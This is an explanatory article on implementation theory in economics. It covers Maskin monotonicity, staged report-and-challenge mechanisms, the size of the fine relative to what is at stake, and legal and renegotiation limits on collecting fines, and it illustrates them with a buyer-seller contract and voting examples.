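# Getting truthful reports with very small fines when only rankings are known, and why large fines are often not credible

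## The problem: a fact the agents know and the designer does not

Implementation theory, a part of game theory and economics, studies how to write rules for people who know something the rule-writer does not. The rules should lead these people, each following their own interest, to the outcome the rule-writer would have picked with the same knowledge. For example, a buyer and a seller sign a contract for one unit of a good to be delivered later. By the delivery date, both will know whether the good is worth 10 or 14 to the buyer, and they want the price to equal that value. A court will enforce the contract but cannot find out which value is correct. The example comes from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, and *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) uses it throughout.

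Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable, meaning that the parties can see it but no outsider can confirm it. Leaving the price to later bargaining works poorly here. A seller who has paid to improve the good wants a price that reflects the improvement, but the money is already spent, and the buyer can refuse delivery until the price comes down. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) studies a similar case and notes that the problem would vanish if the investment were verifiable, since a court could fine the buyer for refusing to trade and pay the fine to the seller.

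A court can, however, verify what people put in writing, so the contract can make the price depend on the parties' reports, though not on the value itself. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) illustrates this with a club and its constitution. A court cannot order the club to take the decision that best fits its members' wishes, because it does not know those wishes, but it can penalise a member who refuses to vote.

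### The terms, using the buyer and the seller

The designer writes the rules and wants the right outcome but does not know the facts. Here the buyer and seller design their own contract, and the court that applies it is the one that does not know the facts. The agents are the people who play under the rules. The state, written $\theta$, is the fact they know, and it is either $\theta_H = 14$ or $\theta_L = 10$. Under complete information the state is common knowledge among the agents, so the buyer knows it, the seller knows that the buyer knows it, and so on.

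Aghion and colleagues write an outcome as $(q, y_B, y_S)$, where $q$ is the probability that the buyer gets the good, and $y_B$ and $y_S$ are transfers of money to the buyer and the seller (negative if they pay). The buyer's utility is $\theta q + y_B$. The seller's is $y_S$, since production costs nothing in the example. When $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome is a lottery. For example, a free half chance of the good is worth 7 to the buyer in the high state and 5 in the low one. Some money may go to a third party, so the transfers can add up to less than zero, but no money comes in from outside.

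The social choice function $f$ assigns to each state the outcome the designer wants. "Price equals value" becomes

$$f(\theta_L) = (1, -10, 10), \qquad f(\theta_H) = (1, -14, 14).$$

A mechanism is a set of rules that specifies what each agent may report, in what order, and which outcome follows from each combination of reports. For example, a mechanism could have the buyer announce "high" or "low" and pay 14 or 10 accordingly. This is a bad mechanism because the buyer will always announce "low". The difficulty is that the designer has to write one mechanism for both states.

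The theory uses equilibrium to predict what the agents will do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing his or her own behaviour while everyone else's stays fixed. Such an equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose a good is worth 14 to the buyer, the seller names a price, and the buyer has vowed to refuse anything above 11. If the seller believes him and names 11, neither can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a buyer who faced a price of 12 would gain 2 by accepting. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the vow because each agent's plan must be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. The threats that remain are credible, meaning that the agent would carry them out if the time came.

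Ordinal preferences are rankings. In the high state the buyer prefers buying at 12 to going without, and in the low state he prefers going without. These two outcomes form a test pair because their order flips between the states, so a buyer who must pick one, with nothing else at stake, reveals the state. Cardinal preferences also include intensity. Buying at 12 is better than going without by 2 in the high state and worse by 2 in the low state. Intensity matters when the choices include lotteries. Suppose a buyer with value 14 can have a coin toss between buying at 10 (a gain of 4) and getting nothing, which is worth 2 on average. He prefers a certain purchase at 11, worth 3, to the coin toss, but prefers the coin toss to a certain purchase at 13, worth 1. In both cases he ranks the sure outcomes the same way, with the purchase at 10 first, the more expensive purchase second and nothing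 last, so a designer who knew only that ranking could not predict his choice.

A designer can implement only ordinal rules, as Maskin and Sjöström (2002) point out in *Implementation Theory*. This means that if a rule $f$ prescribes different outcomes in two states, some agent must rank some pair of outcomes differently in those states. If no agent's ranking changed, the agents would face the same game in both states and play it the same way. A utilitarian rule, which adds up how strongly people feel, can fail this requirement.

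### Why asking both parties is not enough

An obvious idea is to ask the buyer and the seller separately and punish them if their answers differ. Let each report "high" or "low". If they agree, trade takes place at the matching price. If they disagree, there is no trade and each pays a fine $F$. The payoffs (buyer first, seller second) are then:

| Reports | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
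| Both "high": trade at 14 | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Both "low": trade at 10 | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Reports differ: no trade, both fined | −F, −F | −F, −F |

Truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium in both states, for any positive fine. Theorists call this partial implementation, which means that at least one equilibrium gives the wanted outcome. But when the good is worth 14, both agents reporting "low" is also an equilibrium. The seller then gets 10 instead of 14, but if she alone reported the truth, she would get $-F$.

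A larger fine can sustain more false agreements. With $F = 1$, the only false agreement that can hold is "low" in the high state, because a buyer who faced a false "high" would rather pay the fine of 1 than lose 4. With $F = 5$, he would go along with the false "high" too. The fine punishes any disagreement, including an honest report that contradicts a shared lie. Moore and Repullo make the general point that if disagreement leads to an outcome bad enough for everyone, every false report that all the agents share is an equilibrium alongside the truth. With three or more agents, the designer can drop the punishment and ignore a single dissenter. Maskin and Sjöström note that truth is then an equilibrium again, but many untruthful equilibria remain.

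Moore and Repullo doubt that honest people will naturally settle on the honest equilibrium, mainly because the agents may all do better by lying. In their example, a manager asks a team about its working conditions in order to set incentives. If there is an equilibrium in which the whole team shirks, the team has good reason to choose it. The buyer and seller, unlike the team, prefer different equilibria, but nothing in the rules ensures that they will play the one the seller prefers.

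The stronger standard of full implementation therefore requires that, in every state, every equilibrium of the mechanism gives the outcome that $f$ prescribes.

### Maskin monotonicity

In work that circulated from 1977 and appeared in print as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), Eric Maskin found the condition that decides most of what full implementation in Nash equilibrium can do. Suppose $f$ picks outcome $a$ in one state. Now the state changes, and $a$ does not fall against any other outcome in anyone's ranking. Then $f$ must still pick $a$. In symbols, let

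$$L_i(a,\theta) = \{\, b : u_i(a,\theta) \ge u_i(b,\theta) \,\}$$

be the set of outcomes that agent $i$ likes no better than $a$ in state $\theta$. The function $f$ is Maskin monotonic if, for all states $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$L_i(f(\theta),\theta) \subseteq L_i(f(\theta),\theta') \ \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(\theta') = f(\theta).$$

To prove that every rule implemented in Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, let the mechanism fully implement $f$, and let $m$ be an equilibrium set of reports in state $\theta$, with outcome $a = f(\theta)$. Since $m$ is an equilibrium, every outcome that agent $i$ could reach by changing only their own report lies in $L_i(a,\theta)$. Now suppose $L_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(a,\theta')$ for every agent $i$. Then those outcomes are no better for agent $i$ than $a$ in state $\theta'$ either, so no agent gains by deviating and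 $m$ is also an equilibrium in $\theta'$. Its outcome is still $a$, and full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome in $\theta'$ to be $f(\theta')$, so $f(\theta') = a$.

The condition is easier to use turned around. Whenever $f(\theta) \neq f(\theta')$, there must be an agent $i$ and an outcome $b$ with

$$u_i(f(\theta),\theta) \ge u_i(b,\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(b,\theta') > u_i(f(\theta),\theta').$$

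This agent would gladly switch to $b$ if everyone falsely reports $\theta$ when the true state is $\theta'$, but has no reason to switch if $\theta$ is true. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls the agent a "whistle-blower" or "test agent" and $b$ a "test allocation". So $f(\theta)$ and $b$ form a test pair, with the restriction that one member must be the outcome the liars are trying to get.

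Some rules pass the test, and for those rules rankings can be enough without any fine. In *Mechanism Design* (Maskin 2007), an energy authority chooses one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, but only the consumers know the state.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
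| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

If the authority asks Alice and Bob which state it is and tosses a coin when their answers differ, Alice always answers "state 2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states. Bob prefers oil in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority gets the right fuel half the time.

In Maskin's alternative, Alice chooses top or bottom while Bob chooses left or right. Top-left gives oil, top-right coal, bottom-left nuclear power and bottom-right gas. In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is top, which gives oil. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is right, which gives gas. Each state therefore has a single equilibrium, which gives the outcome the rule prescribes. The rule is monotonic because oil falls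 below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking when the state changes from 1 to 2, and gas falls in Bob's ranking when it changes from 2 to 1.

The rule "price equals value" fails monotonicity. If a buyer with value 10 likes an outcome no better than trade at 10, then $10q + y_B \le 0$. When his value rises to 14, that outcome is worth $14q + y_B \le 4q \le 4$ to him, while trade at 10 is worth 4, so he still likes it no better than trade at 10. The seller cares only about money, so her ranking never changes. Monotonicity would therefore require trade at 10 in the high state too, where the price should be 14. This is why the shared lie "low" survived every fine in the table above, and why no set of simultaneous reports can remove it while keeping the right outcome in both states. The buyer's ranking of buying at 12 and going without does reverse, but this doesn't help because neither option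 is trade at 10.

Monotonicity commonly fails when payments depend on what people are willing to pay. In Moore and Repullo's example, a bridge is built because each household values it at 1 and the total exceeds the cost. If one household's value rises to 100, a monotonic rule cannot charge that household more. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) gives the everyday example of firms that pay more to workers with better outside options, which also violates monotonicity. The condition is even more restrictive in voting. Maskin and Sjöström report that if voters may hold any strict ranking and at least three candidates can each win in some state, the only monotonic rules that always pick a single winner are dictatorial.

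For monotonic rules, small fines are known to work in many cases. Maskin's positive result also requires at least three agents and no veto power, meaning that an outcome must count as optimal if all agents but one rank it first. *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2021) shows that when lotteries and transfers are allowed, monotonicity alone is necessary and sufficient. Its mechanism uses finitely many messages and requires no payments in equilibrium. If there are at least three agents and the rule is monotonic even without transfers, the payments off the equilibrium path can also be made as small as desired.

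Rules that fail, such as the buyer and seller's, are harder to handle. The usual approach is to have the agents move in stages and to rely on subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) still lists this among the main approaches. Moore and Repullo showed that it can implement almost any rule in settings with money. Stages help because a later stage can give the buyer a test pair that does not include trade at 10.

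### A fine that nobody pays

In the staged mechanism that Aghion and colleagues describe, the seller may challenge a buyer who reports "low", and the buyer must then pay a fine of 9. In equilibrium the buyer reports truthfully and the seller never challenges a truthful report, so nobody pays. The fine applies only off the equilibrium path, meaning in situations that the rules cover but equilibrium play never reaches.

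The stakes $D$, the most an agent could gain by changing the outcome, are 4 here, the difference between paying 14 and paying 10. The fine of 9 is more than twice that, and on paper the designer could raise it to 90 without changing what anyone receives in equilibrium. But subgame perfection requires only that the buyer's and seller's actions be credible. It assumes that the court would collect the fine. If the court would refuse to enforce a fine of 9 in a dispute over 4, or the buyer does not have the money, the threat fails, and the honest report that depended on it may fail too.

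The size of the fine therefore matters, and the first question is whether $F$ must exceed $D$ or whether better rules could work with a much smaller fine. It also matters who receives the money, because if the seller kept the fine whenever she challenged, she would challenge honest buyers too. In the example, the fine goes to a third party, who passes it on to the seller only if the buyer's next choice supports her challenge. Otherwise the seller pays 9 as well and the third party is left with 18, so it gains when challenges fail.

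A designer who knows only rankings also cannot tell how large the fine must be. Comparing 9 with 4 requires utilities measured in money. The energy authority knows that Alice prefers gas to oil, but from that alone it cannot work out what payment would outweigh her preference. Rankings are enough in some disputes. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (Gans and Holden, 2022) shows how to settle who owns an object using only ordinal information. However, its mechanism relies on a threat to take the object away from every claimant, and the rightful owner would then lose everything at stake.

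## The standard procedure: report, challenge, test, large fine

One way to check a report is to let someone else who knows the truth dispute it, then settle the dispute with a choice that reveals who is right. Moore and Repullo built a general procedure on this idea for settings with money. Two agents know each other's preferences, but the designer knows neither's. The designer questions the agents one at a time, starting with agent 1.

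1. Agent 1 reports his own preferences.
2. Agent 2 agrees or challenges. A challenge must name the preferences that, according to agent 2, agent 1 really has.
3. After a challenge, agent 1 pays the fine $F$ and chooses between two outcomes, $x$ and $y$. The designer has prepared a pair in advance for every combination of report and challenge. Agent 1 prefers $x$ if his report was true, and $y$ if he has the preferences that agent 2 named.
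4. If agent 1 chooses $y$, agent 2 receives $F$ as a reward. If he chooses $x$, agent 2 pays $F$ too and the designer keeps both fines. Either way, the procedure ends there.

If agent 2 agrees in step 2, the roles switch. Agent 2 reports her preferences, agent 1 may challenge, and so on. If nobody challenges either report, the designer carries out the outcome that $f$ prescribes for the pair of reports.

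The outcomes $x$ and $y$ are a test pair. Agent 1 owes the fine whichever one he picks, so the fine does not influence his choice between them.

The buyer and seller need only the first half, because the seller's preferences are the same in both states. If her cost could be 2 or 6 and the price was supposed to depend on it, they would also need the second half, in which the seller would report her cost and, after a challenge, choose between delivering at a price of 4 and not delivering.

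### The buyer and the seller again

The price should equal the buyer's value, which is 14 or 10. If the buyer reports 14, he buys at 14 and the game ends. If he reports 10, the seller can accept this and sell at 10, or she can challenge. After a challenge the buyer pays $F$ and may then buy at 12 or go without. If he buys, the seller gets 12 plus the fine. If he refuses, there is no trade and she pays $F$ as well. The payoffs (buyer first, seller second) are:

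| What happens | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 14 | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller accepts | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Seller challenges, buyer buys at 12 | 2 − F, 12 + F | −2 − F, 12 + F |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −F, −F | −F, −F |

Backward induction solves such a game from its last move to its first. Suppose the good is worth 14. At the last move the buyer has already lost $F$ whatever he does, and he buys at 12 because that leaves him 2 better off than refusing. The seller foresees this, so she challenges a report of 10, since she will get $12 + F$ by challenging and 10 by accepting. The buyer foresees the challenge, so he expects $2 - F$ from lying and 0 from telling the truth, and he tells the truth if $F$ is greater than 2.

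Now suppose the good is worth 10. If the seller challenges a report of 10, the buyer refuses to pay 12. The seller would then lose the sale at 10 and pay a fine, so she does not challenge. The buyer can therefore safely report 10.

This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in both states, which rules out the shared lie "low". The buyer cannot restore the lie by vowing to refuse the offer at 12, because a buyer with value 14 would lose 2 by keeping the vow.

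If $F$ is below 2, the fine is too small to deter the buyer from lying. With a fine of 1, the buyer of a good worth 14 reports 10, waits for the challenge and buys at 12. The seller still exposes the lie and the good still changes hands, but the buyer pays the seller only 13 in total, including the fine, which is too low.

An honest buyer whom the seller wrongly challenges also pays $F$. The designer cannot refund the fine when a buyer refuses to buy, because a lying buyer would then get $2 - F$ from buying and 0 from refusing. Any fine large enough to deter the lie would make him refuse, as an honest buyer would, and the test would not distinguish the two. The procedure therefore protects honest buyers only by giving the seller a reason not to challenge them.

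### How large the fine must be

The number 2 in this example is the liar's gain from reaching the test instead of the truthful outcome. The same calculation works in general. Let $\theta$ be the true state and $\theta'$ the false report, and let $y$ be the outcome that agent $i$ picks in the test after lying. With utilities in money terms and the fine left out of $y$, the lie does not pay if

$$F > u_i(y,\theta) - u_i(f(\theta),\theta).$$

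The challenger, agent $j$, must also have the right incentives. She must gain by challenging a lie and lose by challenging the truth. If the designer uses the same $F$ for her reward and her fine, this means that

$$F > u_j(f(\theta'),\theta) - u_j(y,\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad F > u_j(x,\theta') - u_j(f(\theta'),\theta').$$

A single fine has to satisfy all three inequalities for every possible lie. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) states similar requirements in words for a buyer and a seller. The buyer must accept the test offer after a lie and refuse it after the truth, the seller must challenge only lies, and the buyer must prefer to be honest given these responses.

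With the test at 12, only the buyer's inequality matters. The seller's two inequalities hold even without a fine, because she prefers selling at 12 to selling at 10, and selling at 10 to losing the sale.

The designer can make the fine smaller by raising the test price. Any price $p$ between 10 and 14 separates the two states, and the fine must exceed $14 - p$. At a price of 13, a fine just above 1 is enough, while at 11 it must be more than 3. However, a higher price gives the lying buyer less reason to accept. At 13 he gains only 1 by buying, so he may refuse if he is angry with the seller or if the designer has slightly overestimated his value.

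This also explains the fine of 9 in Aghion and colleagues' version of the example. There the buyer chooses between buying at 6 and a free half chance of the good. He buys if $\theta - 6 > \theta/2$, that is, if his value is above 12. This is the same cutoff as in the test above, but a buyer who lies does much better. If his value is 14, he gains 8 by buying at 6, so the fine must exceed 8. The seller now needs the reward as well, because the price of 6 is less than the 10 she would get by accepting the lie. The buyer's final choice is also less clear-cut, because when the good is worth 14, buying at 6 beats the half chance by only 1, whereas buying at 12 beats going without by 2.

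The size of the fine needed also depends on the buyer's payoff from honesty, which is 0 in both versions so far. In the laboratory game of Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, the good is worth 70 or 20 and the honest price is half its value. A buyer whose good is worth 70 keeps 35 if he is honest. But if he lies and then buys at the test price of 25 after the seller's challenge, he keeps $45 - F$. The fine therefore only has to exceed 10, even though the lie could have saved him 25. The experimenters set it at 25 to leave a wide margin.

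All these bounds are differences between amounts of money, so they grow with the size of the deal. If every value and price in the first example is multiplied by 1,000, the good is worth 14,000 or 10,000, the test price is 12,000 and the fine must exceed 2,000. With a fine of 9, a buyer who values the good at 14,000 would still report 10,000, buy at 12,000 after the challenge and pay 12,009 in all, which is 1,991 less than the honest price.

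A designer who does not tailor the test to the truthful outcome has to allow for the worst case. With test prices anywhere between 10 and 14, the liar's gain can come arbitrarily close to 4, the stakes $D$. If $D$ covers both the test outcomes and the outcomes that $f$ prescribes, the liar's gain never exceeds $D$, so a fine above $D$ is always enough. Without more knowledge of the test, no smaller amount is guaranteed to work. If $D$ left out the test outcomes, the fine could be too small. With the test at 6, for example, a fine of 5 exceeds the difference of 4 between the two contract prices but would not stop a buyer who expects to gain 8.

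The bound can also be zero or negative. Moore and Repullo open with an example of this kind, in which two people divide goods and the rules include no separate fine. If agent 1 lies and is challenged, even his better option in the test is worse for him than the outcome he would have got by telling the truth, so the test itself is the punishment. For their general procedure with money, however, they require only that the fine be "sufficiently large" and do not look for such tests.

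### What the result covers and assumes

In settings with money, the result holds for any rule $f$ that assigns a decision and payments to each combination of preferences, even if $f$ is not monotonic.

The agents' utility must be additive in money, so that a payment of 1 always lowers the payer's utility by 1. Utilities must also be bounded. If the buyer's value could be any number, his gain from lying could be arbitrarily large, and no single fine would be large enough. This problem does not arise when the number of states is finite.

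Moore and Repullo add that they need less than strict additivity. Roughly, the designer must be able to reward one agent by punishing another severely enough. This requires feasible outcomes more extreme than any that $f$ prescribes, and a fine is not feasible if the buyer cannot pay it. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues list transfers of any size among the standard assumptions of the approach, along with agents acting rationally at every stage. The agents must also have common knowledge of the state, and even small doubts about it can upset the result.

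If there are only two agents, the designer collects $2F$ after a failed challenge, so some money leaves the group, though only off the equilibrium path. With three or more, that money can go to an agent who is not part of the dispute. Larger groups also don't require everyone to know everyone else's preferences. Even among a hundred households, each agent needs only one other person who knows their preferences and can challenge their report.

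Moore and Repullo have more general theorems for settings where money is not available in this simple form. They assume at least one divisible private good that everyone wants more of and that the designer can move freely between people. With at least three agents, almost any rule can work, using at most three stages. With two agents, there must also be an outcome that both dislike more than any other that might come up, such as destroying the good. This is because the designer can identify a lone dissenter among three agents as the one accusing the others of lying, but cannot tell who is accusing whom when two agents disagree.

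The mechanisms behind these general theorems are much less natural than the one for the buyer and the seller. Each agent simultaneously announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. If their announcements disagree too widely, whoever named the highest number picks the outcome. Such a disagreement can't be an equilibrium, because somebody could always gain by naming a higher number. Moore and Repullo present these constructions to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

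### How stages get around monotonicity

Simultaneous reports cannot rule out both agents lying by reporting "low", because trade at 10 does not fall in either agent's ranking when the good is worth 14. If the procedure has stages, the agent who objects to the lie can be different from the one whose ranking has changed, and the change can involve outcomes that $f$ never prescribes.

Suppose that $f$ prescribes outcome $a$ in state $\theta$ but not in state $\varphi$. Moore and Repullo prove that a mechanism with stages can implement $f$ only if there is a chain of outcomes $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{l+1}$, starting at $a_0 = a$, and a list of agents $j(0), \dots, j(l)$, such that

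$$u_{j(k)}(a_k,\theta) \ge u_{j(k)}(a_{k+1},\theta) \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,l, \qquad u_{j(l)}(a_{l+1},\varphi) > u_{j(l)}(a_l,\varphi).$$

In state $\theta$, no agent in the list wants to move one step along the chain, but in state $\varphi$, the last agent wants to take the last step. These conditions use only rankings, although the inequalities are written with utilities. If the chain has a single step, the requirement reduces to Maskin monotonicity, because the test pair must then include $a$.

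In the buyer and seller example, $\theta$ is the low state, $\varphi$ is the high state and the chain has two steps. The chain starts with trade at 10. The seller can move to "no trade, both fined", and from there the buyer can move to "buy at 12, with the fine going to the seller". If the good is worth 10, neither wants to take their step. If it is worth 14, the buyer wants to take his step, and since the seller knows this, she challenges.

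Chains like this can work even when the parties' interests seem completely opposed. In one of Moore and Repullo's applications, two partners want to share the risk of a project by having one pay the other an amount that depends on the returns, which no court can observe. Both always want more money, so their choices between sure payments reveal nothing about the returns. But if people become more willing to gamble as they get richer, the designer can offer a partner who claims poor returns a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. A partner who is richer than he claims will take the gamble. The designer has to know how wealth affects the partners' attitude to risk, which can't be learned from their rankings of sure payments.

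Some rules cannot be implemented even with stages. The paper concludes that, under its assumptions about preferences, stages can implement the allocations that competitive markets would produce. But *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence* (Bochet 2003) shows that this is impossible for a class of exchange economies in which preferences are continuous and convex and people always want more of every good.

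### Which rules can be implemented exactly

The chain condition is necessary but not sufficient. In *Subgame perfect implementation: A necessary and almost sufficient condition*, Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen (1990) strengthened it to Condition α. The main addition is that no agent in the chain may already be at their favourite outcome in state $\varphi$ when their turn comes, because such an agent would have no reason to object. They showed that every rule that can be implemented in subgame-perfect equilibrium satisfies Condition α, and that with three or more agents, Condition α and no veto power are together sufficient. This parallels Maskin's theorem for Nash equilibrium, with Condition α in place of monotonicity.

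Hannu Vartiainen's *Subgame perfect implementation: A full characterization* (2007) closed the remaining gap for three or more agents. One of its examples is a vote without money in which agents 1 and 2 have the same ranking in both states and only agent 3's ranking changes.

| Rank | Agents 1 and 2, both states | Agent 3, state θ | Agent 3, state φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e | b |
| 2 | b | c | c |
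| 3 | c | b | e |
| 4 | d | a | a |
| 5 | e | d | d |

The designer wants to follow the Borda rule, which gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place and so on. Option $a$ wins by 9 points to 8 in state $\theta$, and $b$ wins by 10 to 9 in state $\varphi$. The rule violates monotonicity because $a$ loses in state $\varphi$ even though it has not fallen in anyone's ranking. It also violates the no-veto-power condition, because two of the three agents rank $a$ first in state $\varphi$.

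Vartiainen gives the chain $a$, $d$, $e$, $b$, in which agents 3, 1 and 3 take the steps in turn. For these two states, the chain can be played as a game. Agent 3 first accepts $a$ or objects. If agent 3 objects, agent 1 chooses $d$ or passes the decision back to agent 3, who then picks $e$ or $b$. In state $\theta$, agent 3 would pick $e$, which agent 1 likes least, so agent 1 would choose $d$. Agent 3 likes $d$ less than $a$ and therefore accepts $a$. In state $\varphi$, agent 3 would pick $b$, which agent 1 prefers to $d$, so agent 1 would pass and agent 3 objects. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore $a$ in state $\theta$ and $b$ in state $\varphi$, which is the right outcome in each case.

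This game uses only rankings and has no fine, but it contains a severe threat. If agent 3 objects in state $\theta$, the result is $d$, agent 3's worst outcome.

Ties can make implementation impossible even when monotonicity holds. In another of Vartiainen's examples, agents 1 and 2 rank $a$ and $b$ joint first in both states. The Borda rule picks $a$ in state $\theta$ and $c$ in state $\varphi$. Suppose the state is $\varphi$ but the agents play as they would in $\theta$, so the outcome is $a$. Only agent 3 could want to object. The rules must not let agent 3 gain by objecting in state $\theta$, where agent 3 ranks only $b$ below $a$, so an objection can change the outcome only to $b$. In state $\varphi$ agent 3 prefers $b$ to $a$ and objects to get it, and agents 1 and 2 are content because they rank $b$ joint first. This gives an equilibrium with outcome $b$, although the rule prescribes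 $c$.

Vartiainen's exact condition adds to Condition α a limited version of no veto power, which rules out such cases. It also requires unanimity, meaning that $f$ must allow any outcome that everyone ranks first among those the mechanism can produce. If nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes, the limited no-veto condition adds nothing, so Condition α and unanimity together are necessary and sufficient. The proof uses a version of Moore and Repullo's general mechanism, including the contest over the highest number, and shows that this mechanism can implement every rule that any mechanism with stages can.

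*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) points out that there is still no exact characterization for two agents and several stages. For Nash equilibrium, *Nash Implementation* (1990), also by Moore and Repullo, gave an exact answer to the two-agent problem. Moore and Repullo's sufficient condition for two agents and several stages leaves out some useful rules, because it requires that the agents share no favourite outcome and that some outcome is bad for both.

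Echenique and Núñez study a rule that fails this condition. Two people must agree on a policy, such as a point on a line from 0 to 1, and cannot pay each other. For each person, the designer scores a policy by the share of all policies that the person likes no better. The designer wants the policy for which the lower of the two scores is highest. If each person prefers points closer to their ideal, and the ideals are 0 and 1, this compromise is 1/2. If the second person's ideal moves to 1/2, the compromise becomes 1/3. The rule no longer picks 1/2, even though 1/2 is now at the top of the second person's ranking and the first person's ranking has not changed, so no mechanism can implement the rule in Nash equilibrium.

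In their procedure, one person proposes a set of policies. The other either picks a policy from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first person must choose. A narrow, selfish proposal allows an equally narrow reply, so the first person has a reason to be generous. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the kind of compromise the designer wants, provided that neither person is fully satisfied with it. The buyer and the seller do not need a complete two-agent theory, since the procedure with money already covers them if they can pay the fine.

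## Whether a large fine would be imposed, and what the threat of it does

In theory, the standard procedure works with any fine larger than the liar's gain, and nobody ever pays it. Critics doubt this for two reasons. The first, based mostly on legal and theoretical arguments, is that nobody would collect the fine if a lie came to light, so liars have little to fear. The second, based on laboratory evidence, is that the threat of a fine makes people behave in ways that ruin the procedure, even if liars would have to pay.

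### Who has to act after a lie

After a challenge, someone has to fine the buyer and then either pass the money to the seller or, if her challenge fails, fine her too. Subgame perfection applies only to the moves of the buyer and the seller, because whoever handles the fines is not a player in the game.

Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, describe the same asymmetry in auction theory. In that theory, bidders cheat whenever it pays, but the auctioneer keeps to the rules even when she could profit by breaking them. Akbarpour and Li call a procedure credible if the person running it prefers following the rules to any deviation that no participant could detect. A failure to collect a fine is usually easy to detect, so fines raise a somewhat different problem, but here too the theory leaves out the incentives of whoever runs the procedure.

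### A liar who cannot pay

Under limited liability, a person cannot lose more than they have. To deter a buyer from lying about a good worth 14, the fine $F$ must exceed $14 - p$, where $p$ is the test price. A liar who buys in the test then pays more than 14 in total, so deterrence requires a buyer who can pay more than the honest price. A buyer with exactly 14 can carry out an honest contract, but no combination of test price and fine will deter him from lying.

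A larger fine makes this worse. Suppose the buyer reports 10, the seller challenges, and the buyer pays a fine of 9, which leaves him with 5. He cannot afford the good at the test price of 12, so he refuses it, just as an honest buyer would, and the seller pays a fine even though the challenge was justified. A seller who foresees this will accept the lie. For the fine of 9 to work, the buyer needs 21 in cash. With a test price of 13 and a fine of 1.5, he needs only 14.5.

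### Penalty clauses

If the buyer has the money but keeps it, the seller has to go to court, and the court may refuse to enforce the clause. In English law, a clause triggered by a breach of contract is an unenforceable penalty if its burden on the person in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in the contract being performed. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) reports this test from two Supreme Court appeals decided together, one about a large commercial contract and one about parking charges. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, all other developed legal systems have a similar rule.

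The test allows some fines, and the court upheld the disputed clauses in both appeals. Estates Gazette explains that a clause may aim to deter if the innocent party has a legitimate interest in influencing the other's conduct and damages would not satisfy that interest. The seller has a good argument here, because the court does not know the value of the good and so cannot calculate damages for a false report.

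However, the innocent party has no proper interest in simply punishing the other. In a dispute over 4, a fine of 3 might be seen as protecting the innocent party, but a fine of 90 looks more like punishment, although the two work equally well in the theory.

A court may also object to making an honest buyer pay the fine when the seller wrongly challenges him, even though he has broken no promise. Since the penalty rule applies only to breaches of contract, a drafter could try to avoid it by calling the payment a fee for the test. A court might not accept that label, especially if the fee is many times larger than the sum in dispute.

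### Renegotiation

The buyer and seller can also agree to change the contract. After a failed challenge, the seller still has the good, which is worth nothing to her and 10 or 14 to the buyer, so both would gain by trading. If they split the gain equally, the price will be 5 in the low state and 7 in the high state.

If the buyer expects this deal, the test no longer distinguishes a liar from an honest buyer. Suppose he has lied about a good worth 14. He gets $2 - F$ by buying at 12 and $7 - F$ by refusing and later buying at 7, so he refuses, as an honest buyer would. The seller gets $7 - F$ by challenging the lie and 10 by accepting it, so she accepts it, however large the fine is.

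The designer can fix the test by lowering its price to 6. A buyer with value 14 would rather buy at 6 than wait for a price of 7, while a buyer with value 10 would rather wait for a price of 5. But at this test price, as in Aghion and colleagues' version of the example, the fine must exceed 8, twice the stakes.

This repair assumes that the pair must still pay their fines after striking a new deal. If they can cancel the whole contract, including the fines, a buyer who has lied can refuse, renegotiate and end up with 7. No test price and fine can then work, because he will buy in the test only if $p + F$ is below 7, and the lie is unprofitable only if $p + F$ is above 14.

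*Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore, 1999) characterises the rules a designer can implement when the agents cannot commit not to renegotiate. Their incentives then depend on the outcome they will finally reach, which may differ from the one in the contract. The designer can try to leave them nothing to renegotiate, for example by having an arbitrator destroy any good the buyer refuses. But an arbitrator who holds a good worth 14 to a willing buyer has a reason to sell it rather than destroy it.

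### Threats that the designer would rather not carry out

A designer who cares about the outcome may face the same temptation. A government can threaten to let a reckless bank fail and then prefer to rescue it. In *Time-Consistent Implementation in Macroeconomic Games*, Barthélemy and Mengus ask how much ability to commit a government needs to rule out unwanted self-fulfilling expectations, such as the expectation of a bailout. They find that even a very low ability is enough in a large class of one-shot games, provided the government is aiming for an outcome it would still choose when the time came.

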